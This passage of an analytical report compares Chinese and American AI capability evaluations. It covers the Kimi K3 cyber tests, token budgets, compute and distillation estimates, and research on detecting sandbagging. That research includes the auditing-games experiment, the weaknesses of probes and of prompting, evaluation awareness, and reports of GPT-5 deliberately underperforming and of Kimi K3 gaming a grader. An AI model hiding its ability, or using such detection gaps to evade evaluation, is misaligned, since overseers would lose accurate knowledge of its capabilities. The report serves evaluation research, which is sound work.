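The choice of agent software is a less obvious risk. Moonshot AI warned at launch that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the software doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it at each step. Such a fault would have many chances to disrupt a 32-step attack. The choice seems to matter little among compatible programs, since K3 scored 72.9% on Kimi Code Bench with Moonshot's own program and 73.7% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The institutes did not say which software they used, so an incompatibility could have widened the measured gap, but could hardly have narrowed it.

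K3's overall cyber score is weaker evidence than its results on the two tests. CAISI calculates such scores with a method inspired by item response theory. K3's score is based only on ExploitBench, while every other model's is based on more tasks in more areas of cybersecurity. The institutes therefore gave K3 a wider margin of error, which accounts for the small number of tasks but not for the possibility that K3 is unusually bad at this kind of task.

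K3 appears to have come closer to the American models on the network test than on ExploitBench. On ExploitBench, it scored 7.8 points higher than GLM-5.2, which is 15% of the 51.8-point gap between GLM-5.2 and the American average. On the network test, it completed 6 more steps than GLM-5.2, or 34% of the 17.5-step gap. The 34% figure is too generous because the steps are unequal, but if it is roughly right, an overall score based on both tests would have put K3 closer to the American models.

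### Fixed token budgets

Each attempt on the network had a limit of 100 million tokens. A fixed limit can understate the ability of a model that uses many tokens, as K3 seems to. The commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, called it slow and apparently "hungry for tokens", and Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* reported that it used far more tokens than its American counterparts.

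AISI, one of the evaluators, has published the best support for this objection. Its *More compute, more capability* (2026) explains that raising the limit changes the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. According to The Decoder, AISI tested frontier models on seven benchmarks and found that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%. AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

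Whether a higher token limit would have helped K3 depends on why its attempts ended. Suppose two models can complete all 32 steps, but one needs 2 million tokens per step and the other needs 5 million. With a limit of 100 million tokens, the first finishes after using 64 million, while the second reaches only step 20. Raising the limit to 160 million would let the second finish too, closing the 12-step gap. But if the second model stopped at step 20 because it couldn't do step 21, extra tokens would not help.

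GLM-5.2 looks like the second case. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) plots each model's progress against the number of tokens it used. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. The institutes published no such curve for K3, but its one full completion shows that the limit of 100 million tokens is sometimes enough for it.

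A higher limit for every model would not necessarily favour K3, because AISI found that newer models gain the most from higher limits. On this network, though, the American models had reached step 28.5 and had only 3.5 steps left to gain, while K3 had 15 left. A higher limit would therefore probably have narrowed the gap, if it changed it at all.

AISI's main reply to the objection is that fixed limits keep results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI therefore limited attempts at its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates would be so high that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task the models can handle. A better reply is in a footnote to AISI's study of open-weight models. AISI repeated the comparison on a larger set of tasks with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the usual limit, and the open models still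 matched the same closed ones. This answers the objection for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on short tasks, but the study did not include K3.

METR (2026) proposes a general rule that a model's raw score is fine at a reasonable budget if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure must account for spending if the score keeps rising. For K3, that would mean publishing results at several budgets instead of one.

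Testers can also set equal budgets by cost instead of tokens. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or 7 billion from DeepSeek V4 Pro. An equal-cost test would favour the cheaper Chinese models, and is arguably fairer when the concern is what attackers can afford.

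### Four to seven months on cyber tasks

AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months comes from the same study, published days before the K3 assessment. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed model it matched on these tasks at 4.3 months. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind on AISI's internal tests.

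The range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the short tasks, V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 had not been at the cyber frontier itself, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must be more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

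AISI also says that its set-up probably understated the open models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to draw them out. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by trying again.

The K3 results don't contradict AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap, although they seem to show a much larger one. For its estimate, AISI matched each open model with an older closed model that predated the large jumps in cyber capability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The joint assessment instead compared K3 with the most recent American models. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

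It also warns that the study covers only cyber capabilities and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". A model's lag in cyber capabilities can differ from its overall lag. CAISI (2026) placed GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber capabilities, which it judged similar to those of Opus 4.6.

K3 appears to have the opposite pattern. It was close to the American frontier on Moonshot's coding benchmarks, and Zvi guessed that it was about six months behind overall. On ExploitBench, however, it scored less than half the American average. A rule for converting cyber lags into general ones based on GLM-5.2 would therefore have been wrong for K3, the next leading Chinese model. Companies train their models for different skills, and The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from the outputs of American models whose filters block advanced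 hacking.

An overall score can hide most of such a difference. CAISI gave cybersecurity a fifth of the weight in its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model were level with its rival in the other four domains and 44 points behind in cybersecurity, the average gap would be about 9 points. That average would be of little use to a government worried about attacks on its power grid, and the 44-point gap would mislead anyone studying the two countries' competition in office software.

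### No published retest

AISI wrote in July that it intended to test K3 on the same basis as the other open-weight models once the weights were public, and Moonshot has since released them. AISI's list of publications, whose latest dated entries are from 26 October, includes no such test, though the institutes may have tested the weights without publishing the results. They updated the joint assessment on 12 August but still call it preliminary, and K3's overall score is still based on one benchmark.

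With the weights, the testers could settle most of the questions about the July test. They could run the 70 short tasks, use software that returns K3's earlier reasoning, raise the token limit and see whether the model stalls. They could also check that the released model performs like the one they tested in July.

Kimi K3 is better evidence of what Moonshot can build than the company's newest model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the newer model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

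## An experiment in detecting models that hide their ability

Kimi K3 failed to finish the simulated network attack in nine of its ten attempts, and evaluators could not tell from those failures alone whether it lacked the skill or held back. Research since 2024 has found that developers can make models score low on selected tests while performing normally on others. In December 2025, researchers from the UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an experiment on whether an evaluator could catch such a model. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under test conditions, and a second team tried to work out which. The second team classified one of the five correctly, and two of the five after it was allowed to train the models. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

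### What the detecting team could see

The detecting team of three or four people had the weights, test results and full transcripts of all five models. The five tests covered general reasoning, programming, science questions (GPQA Diamond), hacking challenges (Intercode CTF) and noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. The team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest. It was not allowed to compare the suspects with each other, because a real evaluator often has only one suspect. The team had 160 person-hours for the first round and 80 for the second.

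A model counted as hiding ability if it could score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test than it did by default. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak only on the hacking challenges. The other three did not hide ability, but the first team had given two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious. The table shows the detecting team's estimate of how likely each model was to be hiding ability.

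| Model | What it really was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team probably exaggerated these estimates. To win, it had to give at least 90% to every model that was hiding ability and at most 50% to every honest one, which explains why so many estimates are just above 90% or just below 50%.

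### Behaviour alone and internal activity

In the first round, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and look at the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It got only Oak right, while calling every model honest would have given three correct answers. The team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was hiding the most ability.

Nobody found anything suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Models that were not hiding their ability often looked suspicious. The team's AI tool for reading transcripts flagged Baobab's science score of 49.9% as possibly deliberate because it was almost exactly half. Yew kept repeating failed commands, as weak models do, but the team found this suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. Evaluators could make the same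 mistake with a rival country's model if they overestimated its ability from the start.

The team also tried a range of prompts, including some that should not help an honest model, such as Bible verses. It expected large improvements only from models that were hiding their ability. But honest models often improved as much or more, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The only useful result was an 8-point rise in Oak's hacking score.

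Internal activity was more informative. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works. The team trained probes to distinguish models playing honest characters from models playing dishonest ones, then ran them on the test transcripts. The readings were clearly raised for Cedar on many tests. Later analysis found that they were lower when Cedar showed its full ability, so the probes had detected something real. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and they did not work at all on Oak. They also gave a false alarm for Maple, which disappeared when the researchers used a larger set of ordinary conversations as the baseline. The team could have made somewhat better predictions by relying on the probes, but did not trust them enough.

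A model's behaviour can still reveal careless concealment. In a practice game with simpler models, the team read transcripts and caught one of the two models that were hiding their ability. They became moderately suspicious of the other through prompting, and they accused no honest model.

### Why one worked example can restore a score

In the second round, the team trained a suspect model many times over on a single transcript of a stronger model solving one task from a test, then measured the suspect model's score on that test again. One worked solution contains far too little information to teach a subject, so if the model then answers many other questions correctly, it must already have had most of the necessary knowledge, and the training changed only how it responds to that kind of task.

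Cedar's scores rose sharply, by roughly the amount it had been hiding on each test, and the team changed its estimate from 25% to 96%. The team also correctly became less suspicious of Maple. It missed Oak because it had no time to train any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did this training after the game, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points.

But Oak had been hiding only 13 points on that test. An evaluator who attributed the whole rise to concealment would have overestimated the hidden ability almost threefold. Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it, and the honest reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after one example, because the opponent always replied the same way and a model could win or draw by copying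 the moves in the example.

Jordan Taylor and Joseph Bloom, two of the researchers, explain in their commentary on *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that an honest model prompted badly and a model trained to underperform are alike in that each would do better under some other condition. An honest model may know chemistry but misuse its tools or give its answers in the wrong form, and one example can correct that. A rise in score therefore shows that the earlier score was too low, but not that anyone intended it to be.

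The example also has to come from a test on which the model underperforms. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on almost every test. Training Oak on reasoning or programming did not raise its hacking score. An evaluator who suspects a developer of hiding only cyber skills therefore needs worked examples of cyber tasks. The team also trained the models to stop refusing requests, but this recovered no hidden ability and lowered most scores.

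### How much one positive result should count

The experiment can't supply reliable error rates, since it involved one detecting team and ten models, including those in the practice game. The effect of errors is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that an evaluator trains a model on one example and counts a rise of 10 points or more as a positive result. Suppose also that:

- 5% of the models under test are hiding ability (the prior).
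- The test is positive for 90% of the models that are hiding ability (the hit rate).
- The test is also positive for 20% of honest models (the false-positive rate).

Of 1,000 models, 50 are hiding ability and 45 of these test positive. Of the 950 honest models, 190 also test positive. The probability that a model with a positive result is hiding ability is:

45 ÷ (45 + 190) ≈ 19%

One positive result should raise this evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is hiding ability from 5% to 19%, which justifies more tests but not an accusation. If two models in five were hiding ability, as in the game, the same result would raise the probability from 40% to 75%. Two governments could therefore agree on the test and its result but disagree about whether a developer had cheated, because one had trusted the developer more beforehand.

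Some evidence supports a low prior that a model is sandbagging. UK AISI looked for overt signs of sandbagging in its past testing runs, across many models and tasks, and found none, though some models had recognised tests or quietly avoided tasks. This check would not have caught a model trained to underperform without obvious signs. The prior should be higher for a developer who has something to gain, such as one whose model scores just below a legal threshold.

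A second positive result would raise the 19% to 52% if the two results were independent, but they often won't be. If an honest model improves because the example corrected the form of its answers, it will probably improve on the next test for the same reason. A negative result would lower the 5% to 0.7%, but only for the kind of task the evaluator trained the model on.

Comparing countries may only require recovering a model's hidden ability, not proving that anyone hid it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers train models on the tested tasks before dangerous-capability tests, which corrects both accidental and deliberate underperformance. The higher score then becomes the new lower bound on the model's ability, whatever caused the rise.

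An evaluator who uses training to reveal hidden ability must train both countries' models. Suppose that country A's model solves 70% of the tasks and country B's solves 60%, and that the same training would raise these scores to 74% and 68%. A's lead after training is then 6 points, down from 10. If the evaluator trained only B's model, the lead would appear to be 2 points.

Even the score after training isn't an upper bound on a model's ability. Cedar did better after training than it had when the first team unlocked its hidden ability, so what its makers considered its full ability was below what it could do.

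### Follow-up experiments in 2026

The detecting team had correct solutions from a stronger model, but no stronger model exists to supply them for the most capable model in the world. *Sandbagging Threatens AI Safety Evaluations* summarizes a later experiment that addresses this problem. A team trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to underperform on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming contests. Training on solutions from weaker supervisors recovered 85% to 94% of its performance, and ten verified correct examples brought the recovery close to complete in some cases. If these percentages are shares of the full score, a model that could solve 70% of a test would still score only about 60% after an 85% recovery. That 10-point shortfall is larger than the gap between many leading models.

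Training may also work less well outside an experiment. A model that reasons at length may do worse after training on another model's style of reasoning, and open-ended research has no correct solution to copy. A model with its own reason to hold back might also perform well whenever it recognised training and underperform again afterwards. However, such a model would probably have to reason about when to fail, and might reveal this in its written reasoning. The game's models didn't need to reason about this because the first team had directly trained them to underperform. They are therefore more like models altered by a dishonest developer than models that hold back by themselves, so the game is more relevant to rivalry between countries than to accidents.

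Other researchers have looked for better evidence in behaviour alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that psychologists use to catch patients who fake memory loss. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower less than once in 1,000 attempts, so a person with that score almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. The test failed on small language models told to underperform, which tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

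*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats a preference for one answer position as a possible warning sign, since a model that prefers a position regardless of which answer is there isn't answering the question. The paper concedes that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers as well as a normal score. The test based on guessing has another weakness in comparisons between countries, because a model whose developer wanted it to score 60% instead of 70% would stay far above 25% and never trigger the test.

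### Which rival can use these methods

Probes need access to a model's internal activity, and training needs the weights or a service that lets outsiders train the model. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says that outside evaluators often lack such access. An American evaluator can apply every method in the game to DeepSeek V4 Pro, because its weights are public. A Chinese evaluator of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's closed flagship model, can only study its behaviour, which is the kind of evidence that misled the detecting team most. Li Xiaojian, who runs the Beijing testing company Fangcun AI, likewise says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open weights allow more outside scrutiny than closed models.

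The leading country also has an advantage because its own models can write the worked examples. An American laboratory can use a stronger American model to solve a task, then train a Chinese model on the solution. A Chinese laboratory with the weights of the best American model would have no stronger model to use, so it would depend on human experts or on weaker supervision like that in the gpt-oss-120b experiment.

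The method also costs far more on current models. Cedar and Oak each have 70 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 40 times as many. Few outside groups could train a model of that size repeatedly, even for one example.

Training could also help distinguish a skill that a developer has removed from one that it has only suppressed. If training on one worked example brought back most of the exploit-writing ability that Moonshot says it cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's low score would be a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could get from it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that superficial attempts to remove a dangerous skill can leave a model that merely underperforms, even if its developer meant well. If the score did not rise after training, that would support Moonshot's account but not prove it, since the example might have been a poor one.

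### When the model itself recognises the test

A model can also underperform without its developer's involvement if it recognises it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a longer-term goal. As in the earlier test of o3, the testers supplied much of the motive, since the goals they wrote into GPT-5's instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved.

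*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. This awareness distorts a comparison of capabilities only if the model acts on it in a way that changes its score. Most published figures measure only whether models say they recognise a test.

Several Chinese models often mention tests. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, ran an Anthropic-designed test that put models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning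 to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models' scores had risen from near zero within a few months as their general capabilities improved.

The Next Web says that a model counted as aware if it recognised the test and adjusted its responses, while Chow defines awareness only as recognising the test. The percentages are therefore safer to read as rates of recognition than as rates of gaming the test.

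These rates also depend heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used an AI judge to look for signs of evaluation awareness in the written reasoning of 15 models on other tasks. The rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 was one of the exceptions, but its figures imply an average of no more than about 14% even when the cues came from the user, compared with 60% in Neo Research's dramatic scenarios. Ranking countries by evaluation awareness would mean little unless every model were tested on the same tasks.

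Kimi K3 often showed awareness of being tested during a capability evaluation. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, LatchBio searched the model's reasoning on biology tasks for phrases such as "the grader" and found references to the evaluation in 61% of runs. The rates were 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5. K3 referred to the evaluation even when LatchBio had removed every mention of grading from the task.

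But K3 was apparently trying to score well. It spent its effort guessing which answer the grader wanted, and sometimes chose a method because it led to that answer. Runs with signs of awareness tended to score lower than the others and used about four times as many tokens. This doesn't establish that awareness lowered the scores, because a model may start to think about the grader when a task is hard. A model with this habit could run out of tokens even if it isn't hiding its ability, when the test has a fixed token budget like the one in the UK and US test of K3.

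A model may be aware that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that this may make the rates in developers' reports unreliable. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both could tell tests from real use when asked. LatchBio suspects that other models are as aware as K3 but say less about it. Grok's rate of zero may therefore reflect how it writes rather than a lack of awareness.

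Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study of open-weight reasoning models in which stated awareness had little effect on benchmark behaviour, and another in which awareness made Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on FORTRESS, a safety test. Refusals also lower scores on cyber tests, so if recognising a test made one country's models refuse more than the other's, the measured gap would change without either developer arranging it.

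Testers in both countries now attach warnings to their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that readers should consider its findings on evaluation awareness when interpreting the absence of observed failures. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports a similar caution from Fangcun AI, which ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October and found that the model often seemed to recognise them. Both warnings concern the models' safety rather than their capability.

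OpenAI partly corrects for refusals. In a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, the company says it uses probes to identify refusals on some dangerous-capability tests and counts them as successes. If a model solved 40 of 100 tasks, failed 35 and refused 25, its score would lie between 40% and 65%. OpenAI calls the higher figure a conservative upper bound. That figure includes the refusals that the probes find, but if the model had deliberately given wrong answers on ten of the 35 failed tasks, its true ability could be as high as 75%.

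## Estimating a rival's ability without access to its models

In all the evaluations described so far, evaluators had a model to test. When a company keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders have to estimate that model's ability from the company's resources, its released models and any effects they can see.

Outsiders can usually establish a minimum for a rival's ability. A company's best model is at least as capable as the best one it has released. Published results can raise that minimum, since anyone can check a mathematical proof or a working exploit without seeing the model behind it. Observed use can also raise it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an AI hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.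 The breaches show what a person could do with that model, but not what it could do alone.

None of this limits what an unreleased model can do. The usual argument for a maximum starts from computing power.

### How long a compute shortage delays a rival

A model's training compute is the number of calculations its developer used to train it. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and outsiders can partly count the chips it requires. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

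A shortage of compute delays a rival but doesn't stop it, because better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose that the leader trains a model with compute F, and that the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs only F ÷ g^t. A rival with F ÷ 10 can match the model once g^t reaches 10, so it has to wait:

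t = ln 10 ÷ ln g years

Two analyses from December 2025 give very different values of g. Anson Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies Epoch AI's index, estimated about 6. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16 or about 60, depending on how it averaged the data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts these rates with a 2024 estimate of 3 by Ho and other researchers. That estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, from 2012 to 2023.

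| Yearly fall in the compute needed (g) | Basis | Wait for a rival with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2024 estimate, pre-training only | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | Under 7 months |

Ho and colleagues separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods with the formula:

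C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability on their scale, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family had the same training recipe and differed mainly in compute, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6. But k differed so much between the families that g could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The rival would catch up after seven months if g is 50, but would never catch up without more compute if g is 1.

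MIRI estimated more directly how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, so the overall estimate depends heavily on how they are averaged. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A tenfold fall would take about nine months at the expected rate, 40 months at the low end of the interval and five months at the high end.

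Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-authored the paper that estimated 6× per year, argued in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. He also thought it overestimated progress, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or contaminated with their questions. Newer models also do more of their reasoning while they answer, and training compute leaves out that computation. But Shah agreed that 3× per year was too low for a company that is catching up. He predicted that within a year, the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall from 3.8 × 10^24 operations to about 3 × 10^23, a factor of almost 13.

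Anyone claiming that a rival *cannot* yet have some capability should use the highest plausible rate. At MIRI's rate of 200 a year, a tenfold shortage of compute guarantees a delay of only five months. Even that may have been too long for DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses, very roughly, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. If R1 had matched o1, g would have been 10^(12 ÷ 4), or 1,000 a year. DeepSeek came close only on some benchmarks, so the true rate was lower, but an outsider relying on the table would still have expected a much longer delay.

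### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds the rival's compute fixed, although rivals buy more chips every year. It also gives the time needed to reach the leader's *old* level, while the leader keeps improving. To estimate a lasting gap, suppose instead that the rival always has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses equally good methods. By Ho and colleagues' formula, its models are then behind by k × ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, so the lag is:

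0.39 ÷ 0.55 × 12 ≈ 8 months

Using the lowest and highest values of k from the three Llama families changes the eight-month estimate only to six and ten months. This range is much narrower than the one for the waiting time because it depends on the total rate of progress, which the researchers measured fairly well, and not on how that progress divides between compute and methods. CAISI also estimates a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Epoch AI's average for Chinese models is seven months. A tenfold shortage of compute could therefore explain the published lags even if nobody had hidden anything. The agreement may partly be luck, since k comes from only three model families, all from one American company.

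Both calculations assume that the rival learns of better methods as soon as the leader does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this roughly right, because companies learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's researchers. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite limited public information. However, a company that copies a method still has to train a new model, which might take another three months.

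A company with little compute may also be unable to discover the most important methods itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research finding that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If the leader kept such methods secret, its rival would wait longer than the formula predicts.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of these rates by almost a factor of ten, and that most of the improvement might come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a rival could obtain much of that improvement by training on text written by the leader's models.

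### Distillation, theft and hidden chips

Epoch AI's evidence suggests that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs by several times, but probably not by ten. When developers trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, against 79.8% for R1. The version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The compute savings were also far larger on a mathematics benchmark than on GPQA Diamond. Distillation can therefore nearly close the gap on some tests while leaving a wider one on others. A model also needs to learn from its own trial and error to develop reasoning across many kinds of task.

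Theft could invalidate an upper bound on a rival's capability based on its compute. A rival that stole a finished model's weights would immediately have that model's full capability and would need only enough chips to run it. Stealing a training method would help less, because the rival would still have to train a model.

An inventory of chips in China would miss some of the compute Chinese companies use, because they can smuggle chips in or rent them through cloud services in other countries. A developer might also spread one training run across several undeclared sites, a problem MIRI discussed in April 2026.

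The table below starts from a rival that appears to have a tenth of the leader's compute. The last three rows add invented but plausible corrections and assume that efficiency improves by a factor of 6 a year, which is Ho and colleagues' rate. That rate is suitable because they excluded distilled models from their data. MIRI's higher rates may already include the benefits of distillation, so adding a correction for distillation could count those benefits twice.

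| The rival's real position | Remaining gap in effective compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| As it appears | 10 times | 15 months |
| Hidden or rented chips double its compute | 5 times | 11 months |
| Distillation makes its compute go three times as far | 3.3 times | 8 months |
| Both | 1.7 times | 3 months |

A government could also combine the chips of several companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, including smuggled ones. These were spread among many companies, with DeepSeek holding barely 1%. If China put chips worth 10% of the world total into one project while the leading American project had 15% to 20%, the American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. At a rate of 6, that advantage amounts to a lead of three to five months. An outsider estimating the most capable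 model a country could have therefore needs to consider the country's total compute as well as that of its largest AI company.

A developer's reported costs cannot replace a count of its chips. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost was about $5.6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites later analysis that put the real cost nearer $1.6 billion. The lower figure probably covers one training run, and the higher one the company's whole stock of chips, which costs far more. An outsider who used the lower figure to estimate DeepSeek's resources would have set the upper bound on its models' capabilities much too low. DeepSeek need not have intended this, since a company might also report a low cost to look efficient.

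### How much Chinese progress came from American models

In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They also accused American companies of helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, this accusation concerns companies that label data. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the findings came from hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, so the public can't check all of the evidence.

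One of those advisories is public. In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. It alleges that they took billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using intermediaries to hide the requests' origin, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

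Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used the two American models for later versions of V3, though not within the stated period. The main accusation could still be true, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

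American companies and officials have made similar accusations. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that switched between access methods to avoid detection (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to detect distillation because they can see their own traffic, but they also benefit from restrictions on cheaper competitors.

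Researchers challenged Kratsios's claim about Kimi K3 soon after he made it. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that they pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations. Their criticism does not address the advisory, which came out more than six weeks later.

The Chinese government, rather than the accused companies, has issued the most prominent denials. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that China's commerce ministry called the campaign against distillation a pretext for an industrial monopoly. Moonshot declined to comment. In July, Beijing had accused American developers of training on Chinese examples. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that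 the ministry also described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies use too. With this defence, the ministry disputes the claim that distillation is wrong more than the claim that it happened.

The evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models is fairly good, but the evidence that this accounts for much of their progress is weaker. Billions of tokens could help, since Epoch AI says about 4 billion are enough to distil R1, but the amount of data doesn't show how much capability came from it. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs. Kyle Chan, in testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, called distillation serious but said it could improve models only so much and didn't fully explain Chinese progress. The calculation above supports his view, because a tenth of the compute and equally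 good methods would produce roughly the observed lag without distillation.

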